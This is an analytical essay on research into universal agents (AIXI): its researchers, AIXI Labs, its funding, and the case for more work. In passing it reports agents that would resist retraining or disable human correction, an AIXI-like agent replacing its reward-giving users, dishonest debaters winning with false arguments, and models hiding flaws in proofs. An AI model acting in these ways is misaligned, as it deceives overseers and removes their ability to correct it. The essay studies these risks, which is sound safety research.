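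Hutter's publications also became more varied. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* page lists 16 papers for 2022 to 2024, and only three have AIXI or universal agents in their titles. Many of the others concern neural networks and data compression, although some of these apply ideas from the theory. The paper that introduced Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions, is one of the three. Its eight authors also all worked on the DeepMind experiment that trained networks on the output of random programs.

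### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

A separate group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, also took up AIXI. MIRI is a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence since long before the subject became popular. It used AIXI largely as an example of what goes wrong. AIXI suited this purpose because its definition is exact, so a critic can identify the assumption that causes a failure. Luke Muehlhauser led MIRI when he and Bill Hibbard argued for studying AIXI as a form of exploratory engineering. Soares, Bensinger, Demski and Garrabrant, who all worked at MIRI, wrote the best-known criticisms of AIXI as an agent that stands outside its world.

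MIRI's researchers also helped repair the theory. Fallenstein and Taylor, two of the three inventors of reflective oracles, worked with Hutter's student Leike on the 2016 paper about the grain of truth problem. MIRI began to keep much of its research private in 2018 and has since turned mainly to public advocacy. The founders of AIXI Labs see their long-term aims as similar to MIRI's historical mission but intend to publish openly, largely because they expect superintelligence to arrive too soon for their theory to speed it up.

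### Meetings, a website and a link to Waterloo

Hutter and two colleagues, Boumediene Hamzi and Kamaludin Dingle, organised a symposium on machine learning and algorithmic information theory at Imperial College London on 30 and 31 July 2025. Algorithmic information theory measures the information in data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The first symposium in the series took place at the Alan Turing Institute in 2022. Two days before the second, Hutter (2025), in *AIT&ML Community Hub (live now) -and- Online&InPerson Symposium soon (30-31 July)*, announced a website for people interested in Solomonoff induction and AIXI.

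*Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)* says Hutter wanted the site to help researchers meet regularly between conferences, help students find advisers other than him, and perhaps lead to funding for some independent researchers. Hamzi planned a reading group on the 2024 textbook. A reader asked why the group did not simply use LessWrong, the online forum of the "rationalist" community, where AI safety is often discussed. The reply was that most of the researchers the group served were not rationalists. The site therefore had to bring together academics who study information theory and people who worry about superintelligence.

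The third symposium, in Oxford from 27 to 29 July 2026, had a special focus on AI safety. In *Third symposium on AIT and ML AI safety applications*, the organisers wrote that the series had so far attracted mostly academics. This time they also invited work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world. The leader of a project to build an infra-Bayesian learning agent replied that some of the project's members would like to attend.

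The University of Waterloo became another centre through Cole Wyeth, who started there as a doctoral student supervised by Hutter and Ming Li, a co-author of the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. In late 2025 Wyeth and Hutter lectured at a six-week programme for mathematicians interested in AI safety. The schedule in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* lists Wyeth teaching Solomonoff induction and reflective oracles, and Hutter giving a two-part introduction to universal artificial intelligence. Kosoy also gave a series of talks there, as did several researchers in singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a statistical model affects what it learns. David Quarel, who co-wrote the 2024 textbook with Hutter, had by then joined a team applying singular learning theory to reinforcement learning.

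Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, works on agents that remain safe when their designers fail to foresee a danger. He wrote the paper on the KL penalty with Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook. In 2025 Cohen and Hutter also published *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*. AIXI Labs wants to develop safety measures inspired mainly by Cohen's designs.

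### AIXI Labs

Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar announced AIXI Labs in July 2026, although Hutter's homepage mentions it under the news for 2025. In the organisation's name, "AIXI" also stands for "AI X-risk Initiative", where "x-risk" means existential risk. In a job advertisement, AIXI Labs describes itself as a small non-profit based in London with a core team of three. Wyeth is its founder and executive director, Hutter its research director and Ebtekar its founding research scientist. Hutter also works at DeepMind, so at most two of the three work full-time for AIXI Labs.

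The AIXI Labs announcement sets out two aims. The first is to strengthen the scientific case that building superintelligence could be catastrophic, through theorems, experiments and attempts to break other people's safety proposals. The founders hope this will lead to a pause in development sooner if alignment proves very hard, but they plan to leave policy advocacy to others. The second aim is to turn cautious variants of AIXI into prototypes that leading AI companies might adopt. The founders think this could succeed only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy and superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive.

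Wyeth used to work on questions about agents partly out of curiosity, but he now thinks superintelligence may be quite near and is moving to more direct safety research. One reason he gives for the change is that his earlier view of the limits of language models led to wrong predictions.

The most concrete plans are in the job advertisement, which offers a machine-learning researcher £120,000 to £160,000 a year, in London or Berkeley, to set up experiments on agents based on language models. The experiments would test whether risks the theory predicts, such as deception and seeking power, appear under realistic conditions. The researcher would also build safety measures based on the theory and report where they work and where they fail. Applicants do not need to already know about AIXI, which is sensible, since few people with the right experimental skills would. AIXI Labs admits that it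 has to build its capacity for experiments "essentially from scratch".

AIXI Labs also takes in researchers for short periods. When it launched, it had two research fellows, Gabriel Leuenberger and Yegon Kim, and was working with Mikhail Mironov and Damini Kusum, who were fellows of another programme, PIBBSS. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists the lab's own fellowships as quarterly, with a stipend of roughly £5,000 to £10,000, optional help with moving to London, and a computing budget. The fellowships are meant for people who know about as much as a doctoral student. The founders expect later rounds to focus more on experiments.

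The lab's main published result since the launch appears to be *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, from September 2026, which proposes favouring programs that are short given what one already knows. Ebtekar listed AIXI Labs as an affiliation, while Hutter listed DeepMind and ANU. The third author, Danica Sutherland of the University of British Columbia, works in mainstream machine-learning theory. The paper is theoretical and the founders had already mentioned a position paper in July, so it probably reflects their earlier work more than what the new organisation can do, and it is not yet known whether the lab will succeed at experiments.

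### The money

AIXI Labs has three main sources of support. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund have given it grants, and Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports Wyeth separately. Principles of Intelligence, the organisation behind the PIBBSS fellowship, is the lab's fiscal sponsor, which means it receives and administers money on the lab's behalf. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, previously paid for some of Wyeth's research.

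The announcement does not say how much each funder gave, but the Alignment Project's rules give some idea of the scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of up to £1 million. At the salaries the lab advertised, that would pay one researcher for six to eight years, before other costs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project had £27 million in total when it announced its first 60 grants. The average grant would be £450,000 if all of that went to those 60. More than 800 applicants competed, so about one in 13 succeeded.

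Some of this money comes from companies that build advanced AI. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and the UK AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers. The Tactical Opportunities Fund is another backer, so it supports AIXI Labs both directly and through the project. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals, and the companies do not choose the projects. Still, AIXI Labs, which hopes to make the case for a pause, depends partly on a project that AI companies helped to pay for, and its research director works for another AI company.

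The grants may also be hard to replace. The institute first said it would open a second round in the summer of 2026, but according to the project's website, a similar programme is now unlikely that year. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

### How many people work on universal agents

Counting authors is one way to measure the field. The count below covers eight papers published between January 2025 and October 2026 whose main results concern universal agents or an agent restrained by a universal imitator. The newest is *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* by Suwandi (2026), who works at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen.

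| Paper | Authors | Authors not in an earlier row | Hutter among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyeth and Hutter on joint AIXI | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Cohen and colleagues on the KL penalty | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Wyeth and colleagues on grains of truth | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | 13 | 12 | Yes |
| Wyeth and Hutter on missing probability | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Kim and Lee on AIQI | 2 | 2 | No |
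| Ebtekar and Cohen on Golden Handcuffs | 2 | 1 | No |
| Suwandi on approximate predictors | 1 | 1 | No |

The eight papers have 23 different authors. More than half of them appear only on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, and most of that paper's authors work at Google, so about half of the field's recent authors probably share an employer. Only Hutter, Wyeth and Cohen wrote more than one of the papers. Nineteen of the other 22 authors have written with Hutter at some point, and he supervised at least two of them, Leike and Wyeth.

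This count misses some people. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), which extends the agent to quantum information, would add to it, and so would a search through more journals and conference proceedings. A wider group works on prediction alone. Recent examples are *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), which connects Solomonoff's preference for short programs with singular learning theory, a theory with its own measure of a model's simplicity. There is also some commercial interest. The founders of AIXI Labs mention an older startup, Q Labs, that wants to build AIXI.

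In another sense, 23 is far too high, because it includes people such as Bengio, Russell and Leike, who each spend most of their time on other things. Only Wyeth, Ebtekar, Cohen and the four fellows whom AIXI Labs named in July seem to work mainly on universal agents. Hutter, who divides his time, brings the total to eight. This count surely misses some students and independent researchers, so the true number may be closer to a dozen, but it is very unlikely to be a hundred. By comparison, the first round of the Alignment Project alone drew applications from 466 institutions.

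### Working in a very small field

Wyeth published a long list of his open problems because he thought the community was small enough for this to be safe. In a crowded field, researchers often keep their best problems to themselves until they have solved them. He asked only that anyone who started on a problem tell him, to avoid duplicating work. The list includes the exact degree of AIXI's incomputability, the behaviour of the universal prior in a complex but orderly world, and the safest way for a person to use a perfect predictor. By his own account, he has since mostly solved several of the problems, including how to calculate expected utility when some probability is missing, which became the subject of his paper with Hutter on ignorance.

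Training new researchers is harder, because so much of it has depended on Hutter. He receives more applications from students than he can accept, which was one reason for the community site. According to his homepage, he postponed some doctoral scholarships and a postdoctoral position in 2018, the year before he moved to DeepMind. The new fellowships help spread supervision among more people, but they last only a few months, pay at most £10,000 and cannot replace a doctorate.

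Mistakes can also last longer when few people check the proofs. A full proof of the 2016 "formal solution" to the grain of truth problem appeared only nine years later. Just over two years passed before Kim and Lee pointed out unjustified assumptions in the proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal. Neither case shows that the theory's main results are unsound, but if more people had tried to use the theorems, they would probably have found both problems sooner.

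Most published criticism from outside the group concerns the theory's foundations. Philosophers such as Sterkenburg question the universal prior, and MIRI's researchers questioned the theory's treatment of the agent as separate from its environment. People who doubt that the theory applies to present-day AI have mostly said so in blog comments, which are easier to overlook. The group has also criticised its own work. Leike and Hutter proved the most damaging theorem about AIXI, which shows that a bad prior can make it follow almost any policy.

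Suwandi's paper is a better example of what outsiders can add. Ebtekar and Cohen had left approximations of Golden Handcuffs to later work, and Suwandi took up part of that problem within six months. Anyone who builds Golden Handcuffs will have to deal with the errors of an approximate model. An agent that plans with such a model also decides which situations the model must predict, and it tends to choose those in which the model is too optimistic. Suwandi proves that two causes of error can multiply. If a task has a prior weight of one in a thousand, and the agent reaches some situation 100 times as often as the policy that collected its training data, a small average error in training can count for up to 100,000 times as much. Suwandi also gives an example in which agreeing with the ideal agent about when to call a mentor does not ensure that the approximate agent avoids a harmful event.

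Critics of the field's work can also end up working in it. Yegon Kim and a co-author found the gap in the proof about Self-AIXI, and five months after their paper appeared, Kim was a fellow at AIXI Labs.

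## The case for and against more research

Research on universal agents is worth doing if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but it deserves more safety researchers only if they would achieve more there than elsewhere, which is a harder test. Most people who have written about either question have a career stake in the answer. Wyeth, Ebtekar and Hutter run an organisation that depends on grants for this work, and Wyeth warned readers in March 2026 that his career might bias him in favour of the theory. Theorists with other approaches compete for the same funders and recruits.

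### Neglect as a reason to join

According to AIXI Labs, most AI researchers study either methods that are fast and mathematically clean in narrow settings, or methods that work in practice but are hard to analyze for safety. Few study methods that are general enough to describe powerful agents and still allow proofs. If such methods matter for superintelligence, a few more researchers could find results years before anyone else would.

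The claim that few safety researchers work mainly on universal agents is correct. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety employed the equivalent of about 600 full-time researchers, twice as many as in 2022. The eight or so people who work mainly on universal agents would make up little more than 1% of that total.

A field can be small because people overlooked it or because they tried it and left. Legg, Leike and several others knew the theory as well as anyone and went on to work mostly on other things. Doubts about the theory could explain their choice, but higher pay and faster progress in deep learning may explain it equally well. Some fairly easy work also seems to remain, since nobody noticed gaps in proofs for years, and Suwandi quickly made progress on a problem that Ebtekar and Cohen had left open.

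### Problems that allow only one attempt

Wyeth's May 2026 essay *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* makes a second argument, about irreversible mistakes. People's preferences vary with circumstances, and nobody can write them down in full, so a machine has to learn them by interacting with people. But a machine capable enough to do this may also be capable enough to interfere with its own training before it has come to care about what people want.

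Engineers normally fix a faulty system by watching it fail and trying again. A cat detector trained on indoor photographs may fail on a drone, but it will not resist retraining, whereas a superintelligent system might. Wyeth concludes that the central technical problem is to train an agent that generalises correctly around irreversible mistakes. Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that such mistakes cannot happen, while AIXI's hypotheses include worlds where they can.

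An action can be an irreversible mistake for people but not for the agent. Pain and disgust steer people away from many fatal errors, and Wyeth expects developers to select AI systems that are similarly good at surviving. But a system that disables people's means of correcting it may lose nothing by its own standards, so theorems about how an agent avoids its own destruction don't rule out this danger. The Golden Handcuffs theorem comes closer to ruling it out, because it covers every sufficiently simple unprecedented event, regardless of whom the event would harm.

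The argument supports a theory of irreversible mistakes more than AIXI in particular. Plaut and colleagues, for example, study such mistakes without a universal prior. Wyeth also concedes that his essay lacks the equation he wanted, relating an agent's competence to its safety. He suggests that finding it may be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

### Claims that a sceptic can check

AIXI Labs hopes to make the dangers of superintelligence clear enough to persuade leading scientists. The founders say they cannot predict whether new evidence will raise or lower their estimate of the risk, but they expect the evidence to become clearer on average. They promise to publish results that go against their case.

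Cohen listed the assumptions behind his argument that advanced agents would take control of their reward, so he could identify the one that fails for Turner's tidying robot. This precision let the two disagree about a specific question instead of a general impression, though neither has persuaded the other. A sceptic who thinks that real systems do not resemble reward-maximising agents can accept every theorem about such agents and remain unconvinced.

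Persuading people of AI risk may not require theorems. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician reports that conversations and a recommended book led about 20 acquaintances to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5%. The conversations relied on existing trust, and the mathematician expects them to work less well with strangers. Theorems might work better on scientists who don't know the person making the case, but AIXI Labs has yet to show that they change anyone's mind.

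### What people can see inside an AI system

Every safety proposal assumes something about what people can observe and change inside an AI system. Wyeth calls this the "access level", and in March 2026 he argued that universal AI assumes roughly the right level. Developers can see what a language model predicts, but they cannot reliably read the beliefs behind its predictions. Universal AI works with predictions and plans based on them, so the safety measures it produces tend to need only access that engineers might really have.

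The theory gives reason to doubt that people could understand an agent's thinking by inspecting it. Rice's theorem states that no general method can determine from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, so even someone who could inspect all of them could not always tell what they meant. Researchers who start from this theory are unlikely to expect an agent to have a component labelled "human values" that engineers could find and adjust.

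| Approach | What safety researchers work with | Wyeth's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge | The rules and rewards of the argument | It does not focus on systems that draw the wrong lessons from training |
| Assistance games | A model in which the machine serves a person's preferences | It takes for granted that the machine can identify the person |
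| Singular learning theory | The detailed structure of a network as it learns, and the choice of training data | People may not know which lessons they want the network to draw |
| Universal AI | Predictions, and plans that use them | Trained agents may have no plans that people can inspect |

The comparison is fair to universal AI's rivals in one respect, since Wyeth credits debate for making its main assumption explicit. But the case for universal AI is strongest for a language model before reinforcement learning, when its output is a set of probabilities for the next token. After reinforcement learning, the output is a choice of action, and the probabilities are no longer predictions of what will happen. Wyeth accepts that the theory may overestimate how much people can see in such a system.

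He also replies that theorists should work out in advance which features would make a system safer, so that engineers know what to aim for. Candidates include a separate predictive model, training on short-term feedback only, and caution in ambiguous situations. The access-level argument therefore depends partly on developers building systems differently and accepting any loss of performance that these features cause.

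### Designs ready before the machines

Another argument for more research, which Muehlhauser and Hibbard made in 2014, is that theory can help researchers prepare for machines nobody can build yet. One of their examples is a 2011 paper in which Daniel Dewey showed that an AIXI-like agent that depended on human users for reward would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. Dewey instead proposed "value learners", which would learn and satisfy initially unknown preferences, provided that designers specify what counts as evidence about those preferences.

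The example supports half of the argument. Dewey described the danger long before language models could tamper with their own tests. But researchers working on the theory of assistance games still haven't settled what counts as evidence about a person's preferences, so there is no finished design 15 years after Dewey's warning.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, made a more recent version of the argument in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He describes three ways to learn about superintelligence before it exists. Researchers can study the most capable models available, design small experiments that reproduce a problem they expect later, or write down a mathematical model. He distrusts extrapolation from present models partly because of his experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. Sparrow had learned to avoid racism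 when answering factual questions, but after some training on poetry it readily wrote racist poems.

However, Irving's own field shows that theory does not always come first. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Some debaters won with false arguments so complicated that neither side could find the error. The dishonest debater could then ask why the opponent could not point to the flaw, if there was one. Theorists could easily model this problem once the experiment had revealed it, but they still have no good solution. A research group preparing for superintelligence therefore needs people who run experiments, and AIXI Labs is now trying to hire them.

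### Whether a guarantee can survive approximation

The most common objection is that a guarantee about AIXI may be worthless for any system that differs from it, as every real system does. In response, Wyeth proposes looking for results that stay roughly true when their constants change. He expects such results to help people keep a system under control, but not to give it exactly the right values, because small errors could ruin that attempt.

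This answer works for only some results. Martin and colleagues' finding about negative rewards should carry over to many learners. But the unknown constant in the Golden Handcuffs theorem is not harmless, because it is in an exponent. If it is 20 bits larger than the designers think, the punishment has to be about a million times larger.

A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* argues that programs are so varied and complicated that most general questions about them are too hard to answer, and that mathematicians who study them make progress by choosing problems with more structure. Universal AI considers all programs, so it has about as little structure as possible. Its researchers have still proved a good deal, but some of the positive guarantees only become informative after an absurdly long time.

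The founders of AIXI Labs reply that there is no better alternative, because a safety theory limited to fast, provably correct algorithms would have to replace deep learning. Other theorists accept a similar gap between theory and practice. Resolution, a non-profit co-founded by Irving and launched in 2026, aims to prove that certain training methods become safe given enough data and time. It does not try to prove this for neural networks, and hopes instead to bring training closer to the conditions of the theorems. The gap is therefore a reason to be cautious about all alignment theory. It counts against universal AI in particular only where a rival theory has a smaller gap. Singular learning theory may be such a rival, since researchers have already applied it to networks with billions of parameters.

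### Too little time

If superintelligence arrives within a few years, theory may come too late. Extra researchers cannot always make up for lost time, because some discoveries need a long sequence of steps, each depending on the one before. *A note about differential technological development* gives the example of general relativity, which a thousand additional physicists in 1905 might not have produced in a year.

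Some theorists accept much of this argument. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen introduces a group of five, including Demski and Garrabrant, that will continue MIRI's research on agents. Gillen writes that this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority. This judgement deserves extra weight because it goes against Gillen's professional interest.

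Wyeth has changed course for the same reason. He wrote in his profile on a forum for AI safety research that, as of mid-2025, he put the chance of human-level AI in the next few years below 50%, but high enough that he should publish quickly and worry less about academic success. He has since turned to more direct safety work, partly because his earlier view of language models' limits had led to poor predictions. He deserves credit for saying so, but those predictions show that expertise in ideal agents does not guarantee good forecasts about real ones. That is a reason for caution about his argument that the theory describes modern AI well.

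Short timelines reduce the value of theory. If there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will come too soon for theory to help, the expected benefit falls by half. The remaining benefit could still exceed the cost of a few salaries, so the work may still be worth doing. But the risk of finishing too late makes theory less attractive than projects that produce results within a year, such as a warning about a training method that developers already use.

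### Competition from other theories

Resolution now has far more money than anyone who works on universal agents. Its grant from Coefficient Giving includes $108 million that is certain and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Coefficient Giving, which also supports Wyeth, approved the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its areas of interest include debate, singular learning theory, game theory and agent foundations, but its launch announcement does not mention AIXI.

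The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda overlaps even more with universal AI. The institute's *Learning Theory* page describes the danger that a model does well on its training objective but then acts unsafely in a different setting. Ebtekar and colleagues address the same danger when they ask why a system should learn "be safe" instead of "be safe during training". Studying which of these rules real networks learn may produce useful results sooner than studying which one an ideal learner would learn.

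Wyeth claimed the opposite when he began *AIXI Agent foundations*, proposing that universal AI should be a central paradigm for research on agents. The evidence supports a more modest role. Joint AIXI and reflective oracles did turn vague complaints into theorems, but neither deals with agents whose thinking uses up limited time and computing power. Rival theories such as logical induction are at least attempts to do so.

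Resolution's own strategy offers a better argument for continuing research on universal AI. Its founders do not consider any single approach highly likely to succeed, and they expect partial success in one area to fill gaps in another. On that view, a small approach with distinctive assumptions is a reasonable part of a larger portfolio. Resolution also plans to give a small part of its grant to outside researchers. But money may not be the main constraint, because Resolution reports a shortage of experienced researchers and admits that its own hiring could worsen that shortage.

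### Insights that could speed up AI

Safety research can backfire if it helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. A better understanding of ideal learners might help people build more capable learners, and an agent like AIXI would pursue only its reward. A reader of the AIXI Labs announcement asked whether the founders had a plan for discoveries that made such systems more capable.

The reply from AIXI Labs grants that the concern is "not entirely unfounded". Some would argue that people who had thought a lot about AIXI or similar theories played key roles at the leading AI companies, and the startup Q Labs openly wants to create AIXI. But engineers usually achieve a new capability before theorists can explain it, and any useful research carries some of this risk. AIXI Labs says it will not encourage developers to use reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, and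 would, if anything, argue against it.

The claim that theory follows practice is hard to reconcile with the hope of preparing safe designs before engineers need them. If researchers can prove theorems early enough to make systems safer, they may also prove some early enough to make systems more capable. A partial answer is that companies can improve capabilities by trial and error, because most failed experiments do little harm, whereas a safety measure for superintelligence may have to work the first time. Theory should then help safety more than capabilities, though it could still help both.

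The risk also varies between results. A proof that a KL penalty fails would do little to help engineers make a model more capable, while a faster way to approximate Solomonoff induction could be valuable to a company. AIXI Labs expects superintelligence to come too soon for the theory to hasten it, but if so, the theory also has less time to do any good.

### Agreement between people

One reply on behalf of AIXI Labs goes further, suggesting that coordination between people matters even more than technical alignment. Coordination would let people pause AI development, use only systems they have reason to trust, and share the benefits. Without it, a method for controlling superintelligence could become a weapon for whoever has it. Irving thinks that the right time to slow down has already passed, and that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to bring about a slowdown.

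Several readers of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* would also prioritize other work. One would ask mathematicians to help prevent anyone from building superintelligence soon and to study how to increase human intelligence. The post's author thinks it would be much easier to dissuade mathematicians from joining AI companies than to turn them into alignment researchers.

This is a strong argument about how society should divide its effort, but a weaker one about what a particular person should do, because someone who is good at proving theorems may be a poor negotiator. Technical results can also support coordination, since governments are more likely to agree on a pause if scientists agree on the danger. But the results must first reach people who can act on them, and AIXI Labs plans to leave advocacy to others.

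### Five more researchers

The case for more researchers depends on how quickly the value of each additional one falls as the field grows. Suppose five equally able researchers could join either a field of 20 or a field of 2,000. Twenty is close to the 23 authors who have recently published on universal agents, and 2,000 is more than three times the 2025 estimate for all technical AI safety. Three simple assumptions about how a field's output grows with the number n of its researchers give very different answers about how much the five would add to each field.

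| How output grows | Gain from 20 to 25 | Gain from 2,000 to 2,005 | Advantage of the small field |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 5 | 5 | None |
| With the square root of n | 0.53 | 0.056 | 9.4 to 1 |
| With the logarithm of n | 0.223 | 0.0025 | 89 to 1 |

If returns to research are linear, the tenth researcher contributes as much as the thousandth, so it doesn't matter how neglected the field is. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the field adds the same amount of progress, so early researchers contribute far more than later ones.

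The table treats a unit of output as equally valuable in both fields. Critics of universal AI would reject that, since they doubt that its results apply to real systems. If a result about universal agents is only one-twentieth as likely to be useful as one from the large field, the small field is still the better choice by about 4.5 to 1 under logarithmic growth, but the large field is better by about 2 to 1 under square-root growth. Two people who agree about the theory's chances could therefore still disagree about where the five should go, because they assume different kinds of growth.

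Newcomers also need supervision. If each takes up a fifth of an experienced researcher's time in the first year, five of them take up the equivalent of one full-time researcher. This modestly reduces the logarithmic gain, from 0.223 to 0.182. The loss would be more serious if most of the supervision fell to Hutter, who already has more applicants than he can accept.

A very small field may become more productive per person as it grows, because its members can check one another's proofs and run experiments that no one could manage alone. That would strengthen the case for adding the first few researchers, but the case weakens as the field expands. If progress grows with the logarithm of a field's size, one more researcher would add only about 10 times as much progress to a field of 200 as to the field of 2,000. If progress in the larger field were 20 times as useful, the new researcher would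 do more good there. These assumptions can justify adding a handful of researchers much more easily than adding hundreds.

### When machines prove the theorems

AI systems can now prove research-level theorems, both in ordinary mathematical prose and in computer-checkable form (Avigad 2026, *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*). This changes which researchers a theoretical field needs. Resolution sees it as an opportunity, because proofs make it easier than experiments do to separate promising automated research from worthless output. But its founders point out that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that even a correct proof about a simplified model leaves doubt about the real system.

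In *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* (2026), Wyeth writes that yes-or-no answers to all his conjectures would probably not speed up his work much, because his ideas for new conjectures come from the proofs. A machine that supplied the proofs would help considerably more, though he worries that he and his research fellows would learn less from reading proofs than from writing them. A machine that could write a good textbook on any mathematical topic would help him most, but he thinks that by the time AI can do this kind of creative work on safety better than people can, it will probably be too late.

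At a 2026 conference on mathematics and alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, questioned whether any plan for safe AI was held up by an unsolved mathematical problem. Wyeth agrees that nobody has explained how a machine that could prove anything would lead to a safe superintelligence. He thinks researchers mostly study one thing, such as Solomonoff induction, hoping to get ideas about another. He calls this "scrying", after the practice of looking for visions in a mirror. The main danger is that researchers become absorbed in problems that are interesting in themselves and forget why they began. He believes this has happened in much of academic learning theory.

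Making proofs easier to produce could make that danger worse, since a field could produce hundreds of theorems without coming closer to a usable safety measure. Automation would be more helpful for checking existing work, and might have exposed the gaps in the proofs about grains of truth and Self-AIXI much sooner. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* warns that current models often hide or play down flaws when they can't complete a proof, and recommends formal verification because it prevents such deception. The paper also urges theorists to agree on formal definitions now and to prepare lists of 100 to 1,000 questions for more capable systems to answer.

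Some of this preparation has begun. *Math for AI safety* (2026) collects open problems for mathematicians and points them to an atlas of computer-checked proofs that Mario Brčić maintains. According to the person behind the collection, Claude and GPT helped write the problems, generating more than 100 pages of them while the paper was in preparation. Someone still has to decide which of these problems matter for safety.

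Universal AI can make better use of such systems than most approaches can, because its conjectures are already precise. This weakens the case for hiring people whose main skill is proving theorems about AIXI, and strengthens the case for hiring people who can find better definitions or test whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a trained agent.
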